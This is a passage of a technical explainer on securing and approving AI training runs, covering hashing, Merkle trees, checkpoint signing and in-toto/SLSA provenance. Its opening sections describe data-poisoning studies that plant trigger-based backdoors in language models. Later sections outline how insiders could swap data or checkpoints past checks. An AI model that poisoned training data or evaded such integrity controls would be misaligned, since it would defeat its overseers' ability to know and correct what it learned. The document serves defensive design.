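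Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

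The researchers also ran an experiment close to the company's job. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on data that included examples teaching it to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

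The result is limited because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the pretraining experiments didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the study doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

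Later work found that the effect of poisoned training data varies. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and changes during training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison planted in public discussions to make a model favour one name over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. These models are tiny by current standards, so the trend may not hold for large ones. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data looked only at the text that chatbots write, not at what AI agents do with their tools.

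Even with these caveats, 250 is too small a number to catch reliably by sampling. Suppose the company's dataset contains a million chats and someone swaps 250 of them. An approver who reads 1,000 chats chosen at random will miss every swapped one with probability (1 − 0.00025)<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 78%. Comparing digests would always reveal a swap made after the approval.

### One root digest for millions of records

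In 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published *AI Data Security* with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), the guidance recommends using cryptographic hashes to verify that nobody has altered the training data. The flat index in the example manifest is enough for a dataset of 240 files.

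For billions of records the index itself becomes a burden. Five billion SHA-256 digests take up 160 gigabytes, and a worker that wanted to check one record would first need the whole list. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the digests in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one digest is left. With four records it looks like this, where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two digests end to end:

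```
root = H(A ‖ B)
   A = H(d1 ‖ d2)      d1 = H(record 1)     d2 = H(record 2)
   B = H(d3 ‖ d4)      d3 = H(record 3)     d4 = H(record 4)
```

The approvers sign only the root. To check record 3, a worker computes d3 from the record it has read and fetches d4 and A from the storage server. It hashes d3 with d4 to get B, hashes A with B, and compares the result with the signed root. A dishonest server can't supply values of d4 and A that make a false record 3 pass without breaking the hash function. The check also shows that the record is the third and not the first, because a record's position determines which digests go on the left and which on the right.

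Each doubling of the dataset adds one level to the tree. Checking one record out of a million takes 20 extra digests, or 640 bytes, and one out of five billion takes 33.

A worker can compute the tree's root over the whole dataset just before training starts, or it can check each record against the tree as it reads it. The manifest looks the same either way. Checking once takes less computation, and Stokes and colleagues expected it to be enough in most cases. But large datasets don't fit into memory, so training programs usually leave them on disk and use memory mapping, in which the operating system fetches each record only when the program asks for it. Someone who controls the disk can wait until the check has passed, replace some records, and put the originals back after the program has read the replacements. This is the time-of-check to time-of-use gap again, and it lasts for the whole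 run.

A matching root also doesn't show which records the job used. The program might have trained on a tenth of the dataset, or read one file 50 times. A digest computed before launch covers the data available to the job, but the approvers may care more about the data the model learned from.

### A running total of the records read

To record what it read, a training job needs a digest that stays the same whatever order the records are read in, but changes if any record changes. A running digest, which hashes each new record together with the previous result, depends on the order. Training programs shuffle their data, and 32 GPU processes read in parallel, so two untampered runs over the same records would end with different running digests.

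*Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking* (Clarke, Devadas and colleagues, 2003) addresses the similar problem of how a processor can detect tampering with its external memory without storing a copy of the contents. Its functions turn a multiset of any size into a short value. A multiset is an unordered collection in which an item can appear more than once, such as all the records a job has read.

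A simple method is to hash each record and combine the hashes with XOR, which compares two strings of bits and outputs 1 wherever they differ. The result doesn't depend on the order of the records, but reading a record twice gives the same result as never reading it. Multiplication accounts for repeats. The program does all its multiplication modulo a large prime q, keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. The numbers from 0 to q − 1 then form a finite field, in which a product of two nonzero numbers is never zero and every nonzero number has an inverse.

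Let h be a function that turns a record into a nonzero number below q. The running total T starts at 1, and whenever the program reads a record b, it replaces T by T × h(b) mod q. After n records,

T = h(b<sub>1</sub>) × h(b<sub>2</sub>) × … × h(b<sub>n</sub>) mod q.

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so equal factors can be grouped together. If the record b occurs M<sub>b</sub> times in the multiset M, the factor h(b) also occurs M<sub>b</sub> times, and the total becomes

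MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)<sup>M<sub>b</sub></sup> mod q,

where the product runs over all the different records. The total for two multisets together is the product of their totals. Each of the 32 GPU processes can therefore keep its own total, and the job multiplies the 32 numbers at the end.

Here is a toy dataset of three records whose hashes are 3, 5 and 7, with q = 11:

| What the job reads | Calculation | Total mod 11 |
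|---|---|---|
| Each record once | 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 | 6 |
| Each record once, in another order | 7 × 3 × 5 = 105 | 6 |
| Each record twice | 6 × 6 = 36 | 3 |
| Each record once, with the third replaced by one whose hash is 8 | 3 × 5 × 8 = 120 | 10 |

Before approval, a program reads the dataset once and writes the expected total, 6, into the manifest. A job that makes two full passes should end with 6<sup>2</sup>, which is 3 modulo 11. Replacing one record with another that has a different hash always changes the total of one pass, because the other factors have inverses, so the totals could match only if the hashes did.

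Replacing two records at once can leave the total unchanged. Records with hashes 1, 4 and 7 multiply to 28, which also leaves 6 modulo 11. Anyone can find such a combination by trial with a prime this small, so a real system needs a far larger one. Clarke and colleagues proved that, with a suitable prime, finding two multisets with the same total is as hard as the discrete logarithm problem, which asks for the exponent x that makes g<sup>x</sup> equal to a given number in the field. Nobody knows how to solve this problem on ordinary computers for primes of 2,048 bits. Two other functions in their paper are faster but depend on a secret key, which would be awkward here because anyone who held it could forge a total.

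### Why the index goes into the hash

In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) apply this multiplication to training data, in a system that runs on tamper-resistant hardware and adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations. They noticed that hashing the records alone doesn't detect when records are swapped. If the program asks the disk for record 1 and gets record 3, then asks for record 3 and gets record 1, it has still read the right three records and the total is still 6, but it has used two of them in the wrong places. This matters because a job may treat records differently according to their number, for instance by training on easy examples first or using the last thousand for testing.

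The remedy is to hash each record together with the number the program asked for. Suppose the hashes of the correctly numbered records are again 3, 5 and 7. After the exchange, the program hashes record 3 with the number 1, which might give 4, and record 1 with the number 3, which might give 9. The product is 4 × 5 × 9 = 180, which leaves a remainder of 4 instead of 6 when divided by 11. Clarke and colleagues had used the same idea for memory, hashing each value with its address and a time stamp.

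The total is the same whatever order the program requests the records in, but order can influence what a model learns. To fix the order, the manifest has to include the random seed, the number the program uses to generate its shuffle, and the image has to contain the approved shuffling code. The total also covers only the reading of records. Only control over the code can prevent a program from hashing a refusal example correctly and then giving it a weight of zero, so that the model learns nothing from it.

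A wrong total doesn't identify the changed record, and it appears only after a full pass, when the company has already paid for the GPU time. With a Merkle tree, the job can detect a bad record before the model trains on it. The multiplication also takes more compute than ordinary hashing. A company that already checks every record against a signed root may want the total only as evidence that the job read the whole dataset and didn't repeat part of it.

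Partial passes are the main practical difficulty. If the example job takes 6,000 steps with 256 chats each, it reads 1,536,000 chats, which is one full pass over a million chats plus 536,000 of the next. The manifest has no expected total for that partial pass. Chantasantitam and colleagues limit their method to jobs that read every record, and suggest a Merkle tree for other jobs. Alternatively, a fixed seed lets anyone with the dataset work out which 536,000 chats the shuffle selects and compute their total in advance. The expected total also has to include any repeated records, because PyTorch's standard tool for dividing records among processes repeats a few by default when they don't divide evenly.

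### Data that does not exist at approval

All of this assumes that somebody can hash the data before the job starts, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own training data. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, describes a common version. The training program draws a question from a dataset, and the model writes several answers. A verifier, which is a small program attached to the question, gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training program then adjusts the weights to make answers like the successful ones more likely. The questions and verifiers can exist before the job starts, but the answers can't because they come from weights that the run produces.

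Approvers can sign for the things that generate the data. For a reinforcement-learning job, the dataset row of the manifest turns into several rows:

| Part of the job | What the manifest can contain | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions or tasks | The root digest of the set and the rates for drawing from it | Little |
| Environment in which the model acts, such as a simulated office computer | The image digest and a digest of its starting files | Anything live, such as a website |
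| Verifier programs | The digest of the code | Mistakes that the model learns to exploit |
| Grader model | Digests of its weights, prompt and settings | Small differences in scores between runs |
| Model's answers | The digest of the starting checkpoint, the sampling settings and the seed | The answers themselves |

A grader may be a model rather than a program. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes verifiers that are trained models, classifiers or specialised tools. Such a grader influences the result about as much as a dataset does. Someone who adds "prefer confident answers" to its prompt changes what the model learns without touching the questions or the training code. If the job sends answers to an outside company's model for grading, the manifest can contain only that model's name, and the outside company can update the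 model at any time. Running the grader in-house, from weights with a signed digest, avoids this problem. *ReSyn* mentions an additional reward that programs sometimes give for the right format. The rule for that reward also has to be in the signed settings.

Using the same seed, weights and questions doesn't guarantee the same answers, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. This changes the rounding, and one different word early in an answer can change everything after it. A signed seed does prevent an engineer from trying many seeds and keeping the run they like best, as long as the company also records jobs that were started and abandoned.

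For the answers and scores, the company has to rely on a record that the job keeps while it runs. For each answer, the job can record the question's number, the text, the score and the digest of the grader. Because the entries are in order, the job can also keep a running digest of them. If it sends the latest value to a separate server every few minutes, nobody can later rewrite the earlier entries unnoticed. A reviewer can then rerun the verifier programs on 1,000 random entries. If 1% of the scores had been altered, the chance of missing every altered one would be about 1 in 23,000. If the grader is a model, the reviewer has to allow for small differences in the scores.

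That check would not show whether the model wrote the answers. Chantasantitam and colleagues partly solve this for single answers by having the hardware sign the digests of the question, the model and the response together. They list fine-tuning and evaluation as supported operations, but not reinforcement learning, where the weights change at every step. Hashing 16 gigabytes of weights at each of 6,000 steps would take a single processor core 17 to 50 hours in total. Splitting the weights into pieces under a Merkle tree would let many cores share the work.

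Model-written examples are easier to tie to the approval if another model writes them before the run, because they are then an ordinary dataset with a digest. The approvers may still want to know which model wrote them and from what prompts. Someone could generate 100,000 examples and submit only the 5,000 that favour a particular view, and the signed evidence for each one would still be genuine. Chantasantitam and colleagues raise the same worry about operators who rerun a model and show only the favourable answers. They suggest that the verifier issue one-time numbers that expire, and ask for evidence about a whole session rather than a single reply. In a training job, the selection rule should be part of the approved code, and the job should log the examples it rejected as well as those it kept.

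## How can an approval cover checkpoints, restarts and changes made during the run?

The manifest for the fine-tuning job contains the digest of one checkpoint, `sha256:d95f…2e60`, the 8-billion-parameter model that training starts from. The job saves new checkpoints every few hours, and when it ends someone copies the last one to the servers that customers use. Anyone who can replace one of these files can change the model without changing the code or the data. They could do it before the job loads its starting model, before it reloads its latest saved state after a crash, or between the end of training and release. In the ByteDance case, former colleagues alleged interference with such a file, the stored weights of a text encoder.

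### The model a run starts from

The weak manifest gives the starting checkpoint as `base-8b`. Names like this often refer to models on Hugging Face, where a model's address consists of an account name and a model name. In 2025 Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, showed that after an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that had been failing because the original model was gone would then start working again, but with the replacement model.

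If the original owner had moved the model to a new account before deleting the old one, requests to the old address would still work, because Hugging Face redirects them to the new address. Users would therefore have no reason to update their code. Once somebody else registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch that person's files.

The researchers tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that let customers launch models from Hugging Face. Both services still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered abandoned names, uploaded models with hidden code and gained access to the environments in which the services ran them. They then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim. Google, which learned of the problem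 in February 2025, now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment.

Unit 42 recommends pinning a model to a specific commit or keeping a private copy. The digest in the strong manifest has the same effect, unless the account changed owners before the engineer computed the digest.

### Checkpoint files that run code

For years most Python programs saved models with pickle, a standard Python tool. Loading a pickle file runs a small program inside it that rebuilds the saved objects. PyTorch's checkpoint format is a container with pickle files inside. Whoever writes such a file can include other instructions, which would run inside the approved image with the job's access to data. Those instructions could alter the training program in memory after the launcher has checked everything else. The launcher therefore has to verify the checkpoint's digest before any program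 loads it.

Weights-only formats remove the embedded program. Hugging Face's safetensors format stores arrays of numbers and one block of descriptive text. PyTorch now loads only weights by default, and if a user turns on pickle loading, it runs only functions from a fixed list.

Loading a checkpoint can run an attacker's code even when the weights are in a safe format such as safetensors. Unit 42 examined three libraries, from NVIDIA, Salesforce and a team at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, that read a model's description and passed parts of it to Hydra, a settings tool that can call any function named in a settings file. An attacker could therefore put code in the description. Two of the libraries worked only with safetensors files. The developers fixed all three in 2025 by accepting only expected names, and Unit 42 found no attacks that used the flaws. But it counted more than a hundred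 Python libraries behind models on Hugging Face, of which almost 50 used Hydra in some way. The manifest's index of checkpoint files should therefore include the description and settings files as well as the weights.

A company that bans pickle for downloaded models may still use it for its own restarts. To resume training, a program needs the weights, the optimizer's running averages for each weight, the step number, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. The arrays can go in a safetensors file and the rest in plain text, but somebody has to write the code to save them that way. No file format can prevent the weights themselves from containing a backdoor.

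### What a model signature covers

Model signing is the standard tool for protecting a finished model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for it in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain the design in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A program lists the model's files with a digest of each, then signs the list once. The signature goes in a separate file, so it works with any model format. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

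Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a signed list that pairs each file's path with its digest, computed with the hash function SHA-256 or BLAKE2. The list uses a standard format from in-toto, an open-source project for signed records of how people produce software. An envelope holds the list and its signature, and an outer bundle adds what a recipient needs to check them, such as a certificate. In Red Hat's demonstration, an engineer signs a small language model and deletes its `config.json`, and the next check fails.

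If one signature covers the whole list of files, verification fails when an attacker combines weights from one version with settings from another. Signing each file separately would be simpler, but the mixture would pass because each file would have a valid signature. A user who needs only some of the files can still check just those against the signed list.

The recipient also has to decide whose signature to accept. With Sigstore, an open-source signing service, a training job can get a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to the job's own identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a public log records each signing, so a company can notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name. Someone who takes over an abandoned Hugging Face account can also sign a model, so checking the signature protects recipients only if they specify in advance which identity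 should have signed.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes signed claims that a model's files have a certain digest, that a certain process made the model from certain inputs, and that the model has some property, such as a test score. A basic model signature covers only the digest, so it doesn't establish which data or code went into the model, whether anyone approved the run, or how the model behaves. Google (2025) adds that the guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Maruseac and colleagues list training data and hardware among the details they hope to add. In an internet draft, which is an individual proposal with no standing as a standard, Sharif criticises Sigstore for the same omission and proposes an unbroken chain of signatures from the training data to the model's answers.

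The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between, and a signature made only at publication would cover the altered files.

### Hashing a terabyte

Checking every checkpoint usually takes little time. Suppose a program stores each weight and two running averages for it, at four bytes per number. The example's 8 billion weights then take up 96 gigabytes, and a model with about 80 billion weights takes up a terabyte. If one processor core hashes 2 gigabytes per second, it hashes the terabyte in 500 seconds. If the program splits the files into 32 equal shards and gives each its own core, hashing takes about 16 seconds.

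Reading a terabyte in 16 seconds requires storage that delivers 64 gigabytes per second. At 10 gigabytes per second, reading alone takes 100 seconds, and extra cores don't help. Hashing the data in memory as the program saves it avoids reading it back from storage. It also removes the opportunity for someone to replace the file after the program writes it and before another program computes its digest.

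The digest of a list of shard digests differs from the digest of the whole file, so the manifest has to specify the shard size. Otherwise an untampered checkpoint would fail the check.

### How often long runs stop

Most published evidence on interruptions comes from large pretraining runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training at Meta, more than eight a day. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta's engineers attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Routine maintenance, including firmware and Linux kernel upgrades, interrupted training about once a day. The software beneath the container image therefore changed during the run, and a manifest like the example's would not have recorded the change.

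In a smaller and more recent case, *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, where a single GPU failure meant restarting the entire job. Hardware trouble occurred almost every week. The team kept four spare machines, swapped one in when a machine failed and relaunched from the latest checkpoint. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers models trained on a new research cluster, reports that engineers had to submit a new job by hand after each error. Once the cluster opened to other users, each new job also had to wait until enough machines were free.

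Every restart reopens the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, and someone resubmitting a job by hand at night may change the command. The cluster should therefore compare each restart with the manifest, as it did the first launch. The Salamandra engineers note that Slurm lets users queue a follow-up job that depends on an earlier one, so a team can prepare its restarts in advance under the same approval.

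The example manifest requires the job to start by 18:00 UTC on 11 December, so a restart on the 12th would fail. Its limit of 1,536 GPU-hours is exactly 48 hours on 32 GPUs, which leaves no time to repeat steps lost in a crash. The approvers could set one deadline for the first start, a later one for restarts, and a compute limit with some slack.

### Linking three segments

A restart splits a run into segments, each of which loads a checkpoint and saves others. To bind them together, the launcher computes the digest of the checkpoint it is about to load, and the training program computes the digest of each one it saves. The job signs both digests and sends them to a separate server. A reviewer then requires four equalities:

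```
input of segment 1    = starting checkpoint in the manifest
input of segment 2    = output of segment 1
input of segment 3    = output of segment 2
finished model        = output of segment 3
```

Suppose a machine in the example job fails at step 2,140. The last checkpoint is from step 2,000, so the second segment resumes there and repeats 140 steps. At step 4,500 the company stops the job for maintenance. The last row of the table shows the same run, except that while the machines are down, somebody replaces the step-4,500 checkpoint with a copy trained further on unapproved chats.

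| Segment | Steps | Input digest | Output digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2,000 | `d95f…2e60` | `3b7a…c814` |
| 2 | 2,000 to 4,500 | `3b7a…c814` | `90de…1f4b` |
| 3, untouched | 4,500 to 6,000 | `90de…1f4b` | `f26c…a053` |
| 3, after the swap | 4,500 to 6,000 | `6e11…d7a9` | `b8c2…447e` |

The launcher finds `6e11…d7a9` instead of `90de…1f4b` and does not start. If the launcher isn't built to stop on a mismatch, training continues, but the records no longer link up, and a reviewer can see the break between the second and third segments. The same comparison catches a swapped starting model, which breaks the link to the manifest, and a swapped finished model, which breaks the link to `f26c…a053`. The in-toto project has rules that match one step's output to the next step's input in this way.

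Matching digests alone aren't enough. If an insider ran an extra job from the step-4,500 checkpoint with different data, and the third segment continued from its output, every link would still match. Each record therefore also needs the digest of the manifest, the digest of the resolved settings, and the step numbers, which would reveal the extra segment. The chain doesn't detect altered code inside a segment, because the altered program would save bad weights and compute a correct digest of them.

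Some legitimate changes also break the chain. Before release, a company usually strips the training state from the last checkpoint and may store the weights at lower precision, so the released file has a new digest. The conversion needs its own record of the input, the conversion program and the output. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing every such derived model, and places linked signatures at the second of its three maturity levels.

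A reviewer may also want to open the checkpoint a run resumed from, but it may no longer exist. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, kept a permanent checkpoint every 20,000 steps of its 8-billion-parameter run and deleted the more frequent temporary ones. Keeping every checkpoint that a run resumed from would be easy for the example job, but a run with 466 interruptions and 1-terabyte checkpoints would need up to 466 terabytes of storage.

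### Runs that change on purpose

So far the three segments have run the same program with the same settings, but published logs show that long runs often change the program or the settings. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 992 GPUs over about two months. The run had at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the team repeatedly changed the training method. When the loss (the measure of the model's prediction errors) shot up, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They also cut the limit on the size of each update (gradient clipping) from 1.0 to 0.3, switched to another optimizer and back again, and moved to a newer version of the Megatron training library.

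Newer, smaller models also change during training. Marin's 8-billion-parameter run had five phases, none planned in advance. The team changed the data mix as one dataset ran low, and raised the batch size and learning rate when it moved to new hardware. It also found that it had been using an older model's settings for encoding word positions, and corrected them mid-run.

The log of Marin's 32-billion-parameter run is even more useful because it includes mistakes. After about 70,000 steps the loss became unstable. The team had added a filter to limit unusually large updates but accidentally turned it off for several thousand steps, which they think may have made things worse. At step 80,000 they rebuilt the optimizer's state offline, but the fix didn't last. They then tried a different optimizer, which also failed. Finally they changed the model's architecture and loaded the old weights into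 it. The loss jumped, recovered within about 10 billion tokens and stayed stable.

Later the team trained 32,000 steps from the checkpoint at step 160,000, found two problems and started again from that checkpoint. One problem was stale data. Their maths data had included the test questions of GSM8K, a standard maths benchmark. The team updated the preprocessing code to drop them, but the cluster had cached the old data and trained on that. An approver who read the corrected code would have seen no sign of this, but a digest of the processed files would have differed from that of a clean rebuild.

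A linked record of this run would form a tree with several abandoned branches and the finished model at the end of another. The company needs to record the abandoned branches for the same reason it needs to record abandoned seeds.

Newer runs also change during training. According to AI Council's abstract of a talk on Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model made of many specialised subnetworks, the engineers made six changes at once when the part that chooses between subnetworks began to fail. In September 2026, two weeks into Marin's largest run, Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, described it as going "almost boringly well". At launch, the project had published the architecture, the data and the loss it expected. The loss chart in Dial (2026), *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, marks the changes the team had made by the time the run ended on 5 November. They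 had changed the code that moves data between machines, updated the data mix twice and lengthened the text the model sees at once from about 4,000 to 16,000 and then 65,000 tokens.

Publishing a predicted loss before a run is an easy way to spot possible unplanned changes. Marin's previous large model, with 129 billion parameters, finished within 1% of its predicted loss, so a large gap would have been a reason to look for one. This check does not protect against deliberate poisoning, because 250 documents among 18 trillion tokens would barely change the average loss.

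### Three rules for changes

A company can require a new approval for each change, approve a range of changes in advance, or let engineers make changes immediately and review the log afterwards. The table applies each rule to changes from the published runs.

| Change | Approve each one | Approve ranges in advance | Log now, review later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT: lower learning rate after the loss shot up | 992 GPUs wait for signatures | Continues if the range goes low enough | Continues |
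| Marin 32B: filter turned off by accident | The launcher refuses the changed settings, which exposes the mistake | Same, unless the filter is an adjustable setting | Continues; reviewers find it in the log |
| Marin 32B: new architecture | Waits for signatures | Waits for signatures, since nobody would have listed it | Continues; rejection would discard all later training |
| Marin 535B: longer texts | Waits for signatures | Continues if the manifest contains the schedule | Continues |

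Approving each change keeps the manifest accurate but can delay the run. If OPT's engineers had waited four hours for two signatures, the 992 GPUs would have sat idle for almost 4,000 GPU-hours each time, because there is little point in continuing to train after the loss has shot up. Small teams would struggle too. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a researcher who kept that run going while mostly working on other projects. Restarts with identical digests should need no signature, so most interruptions would not require approval. For the rest, the company can have approvers on call.

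To let settings vary within a range, the manifest can contain the approved settings file plus a list of lines that may change, for example a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.00001 and gradient clipping between 0.3 and 1.0. The launcher then checks that those values are within their limits and that every other line is identical. It can't just compare the file's digest, as it does for a single settings file, because any changed value gives a new digest. The approvers have to judge each range by its worst end. If they let the share of refusal examples vary between one in ten and one in twenty, an insider can choose one in twenty for the whole run. Settings also interact, so a combination of values may be worse than any single extreme.

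Deciding which fields may vary is hard because a hardware change can affect the training itself. In Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, the team went from four groups of processors to three and cut the batch from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 so that the number would divide by three. Marin's *Training a Language Model*, a guide to the project's current software, leaves the hardware out of the fingerprint that identifies a run, but has the engineer specify the architecture, data weights, optimizer and batch size explicitly. Under this software such a change would at least be visible, because the engineer would have to alter the batch size too.

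Logging a change now and reviewing it later suits emergencies, and Google allows similar emergency overrides in its own clusters. It only works if the engineer can't edit the log, the review has a deadline and nobody can release the model before the review. If the change is rejected, the job goes back to the last approved checkpoint, as Marin did voluntarily when it discarded 32,000 steps. If the review happens within 24 hours, the example job would lose at most 768 GPU-hours, half its allowance.

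Restoring an old checkpoint doesn't undo everything a job has done. If an engineer adds a network destination at night and the job sends customers' chats there, discarding the weights the next morning won't bring the chats back. Changes to network access, restricted datasets and who can read the output therefore need signatures before they take effect, however urgent the repair. A learning-rate change can be signed the next morning, because restoring a checkpoint from before the change undoes its effect on the weights.

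## What do in-toto and SLSA records show about a training run?

A company that links the segments of a run by their digests still has to choose a format for the records, decide who signs them and write rules for checking them. Software engineers have already done this for ordinary programs, and a training run is similar enough to a software build that the company can reuse their work. In both, a machine takes input files, runs a command and produces a file that other people rely on. Two open projects supply the formats. in-toto defines signed records of who did what to which files. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what the record of a build has to contain and grades how hard it is to forge.

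### The layout and the links

Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) argued in *in-toto* that securing each step of software production separately leaves the gaps between steps unprotected. In one attack they cite, hackers broke into a web server and redirected people downloading Linux Mint, a free operating system, to a modified copy. Every package in the copy had a signature. The copy's checksum didn't match the one on the site, but nothing compared the two before people installed it.

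Under in-toto, the person in charge of a project signs a layout, a file that lists the steps of production and who may carry out each one. The person or build server that carries out a step signs a record of it, called a link. The recipient of the finished product compares the links with the layout.

For the fine-tuning job, a layout might have three steps, called `build`, `approve` and `train`. The entry for `train` could look like this, slightly simplified:

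```
step                train
threshold           1
permitted signer    training service
expected command    python /app/train.py --settings /run/settings.json
expected materials  MATCH image          WITH MATERIALS FROM approve
                    MATCH settings.json  WITH MATERIALS FROM approve
                    MATCH dataset-index  WITH MATERIALS FROM approve
                    MATCH base-8b-index  WITH MATERIALS FROM approve
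                    DISALLOW *
expected products   CREATE support-8b/*
                    DISALLOW *
```

Materials are the files a step uses, and products are the files it leaves behind. A `MATCH` rule requires a file to have the same digest as in another step's link, so the job must use the image, settings, dataset and checkpoint that the approvers signed for. A `MATCH` rule in the `approve` step can also require the image to match the build server's output. `CREATE` permits new files in the output folder, and `DISALLOW *` rejects any file that no earlier rule accepted. in-toto recommends ending most rule lists with `DISALLOW *`, because a file that no rule mentions would otherwise pass.

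After the run, the training service signs a link:

```
name        train
command     python /app/train.py --settings /run/settings.json
materials   image          7c1e…b09d
            settings.json  e48a…5f13
            dataset-index  03bd…c7a2
            base-8b-index  d95f…2e60
products    support-8b/model-index  4a6d…91ce
byproducts  return value 0, text of the log
```

To verify the model, a program first checks the layout's signature and expiry date. For each step, it discards links with invalid signatures and checks that enough remain to meet the threshold. It then applies the file rules and runs any inspections, which are extra commands in the layout, such as one that looks for unexpected files in an archive. In the researchers' tests on a laptop, verification added less than 0.6 seconds to installing a software package.

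The published procedure compares signatures and files but not commands, so the company should check the start command separately. The rules also apply only to files in the link. The in-toto recording tool hashes only the files it is told to hash, so if the job downloads a package into some other folder, the package never appears in the link and `DISALLOW *` cannot reject it.

Some steps, such as a training run with restarts, take more than one command. For these, in-toto can sign a preliminary link containing the digests of the materials when the step starts, and complete it when the step ends. A 48-hour job would then have a signed list of its inputs even if it crashed.

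### Thirty past compromises

Torres-Arias and colleagues evaluated in-toto against 30 software supply-chain breaches and incidents from January 2010 to January 2019. They used public accounts, rather than re-enactments, to work out which attacks three existing in-toto deployments would have caught.

In 23 of the 30 incidents, the attackers had no signing key, and all three deployments would have caught the attack. Six of the other seven involved a compromised key, and the seventh probably did. A deployment for cloud software would have missed five of those seven, so it would have caught 25 incidents (83%). Debian's deployment, in which several parties build the same package and compare the results, would have caught 27 (90%). The deployment at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, would have caught all 30.

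The differences came mainly from signature thresholds. The cloud deployment accepted one signature for each step, so an attacker with one stolen key could fake a step. These figures are the designers' own assessment of their tool and assume that every victim had set it up properly and that users ran the checks.

A training run is in the same position as the cloud deployment. With a threshold of two, two parties would each have to run the job and report the same digests. That would double the compute, and the two sets of weights would rarely be identical because of differences in GPU rounding. The company can require two signatures for the `approve` step, as in the example manifest, but the `train` step will normally have one signer, the training service. If someone steals the service's key, the company can publish a new layout that omits the key. Every link the key signed then stops counting,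 including those from honest runs, so the company loses its evidence about earlier models.

### Statements about an artifact

in-toto's newer format can hold any signed claim about an artifact, not only a record of a step. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which lists one or more artifacts with their digests, a predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim, and a predicate, which contains the claim itself. For the finished model, the subject would be `4a6d…91ce` and the predicate might describe how the company trained it. Tan and colleagues propose writing their list of training claims as in-toto predicates.

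Verifiers match the subject by digest, not by name. A statement can contain digests from several hash functions, and a match on any one of them is enough, so a company's verifier should not accept a weak function such as SHA-1 alongside SHA-256.

### A training run as a build

SLSA's build provenance is one type of predicate. It describes a build in terms that also fit a training job, with the cluster as the build platform and the model as the output. SLSA defines these main fields:

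- The build type identifies the template for the job, such as "start the image, run the launcher, pass it the settings file". It should link to a document that explains the parameters.
- External parameters are values that the user sets, such as the image and the dataset. A verifier has to check them.
- Internal parameters are values that the platform sets. They are optional, and a verifier doesn't have to check them because it already trusts the platform.
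- Resolved dependencies are the files that the build fetched, with their digests.
- The builder is an identifier for the platform, including the software, hardware and people that a verifier has to trust.

The record can also include the start and end times. The fields of the strong manifest would fit into it as follows:

| Manifest field | Place in the provenance |
|---|---|
| Image | External parameter, with the digest as part of the value |
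| Start command | External parameter, or part of the build type if it never changes |
| Settings | External parameter: the digest of the resolved file |
| Dataset | External parameter: the digest of the index |
| Starting checkpoint | External parameter: the digest of the index |
| Permitted network destinations | External parameter if the engineer can choose them |
| Compute limit | External parameter; the start and end times allow a rough check |
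| Output location | External parameter; the model's digest goes in the subject |
| Approvers | No standard field; they sign a separate statement about the manifest |
| Expiry | No standard field; the verifier compares the manifest's date with the start time |

The company should add the manifest's digest as another external parameter. Without it, a reviewer could see which files the run used but not which approval it relied on.

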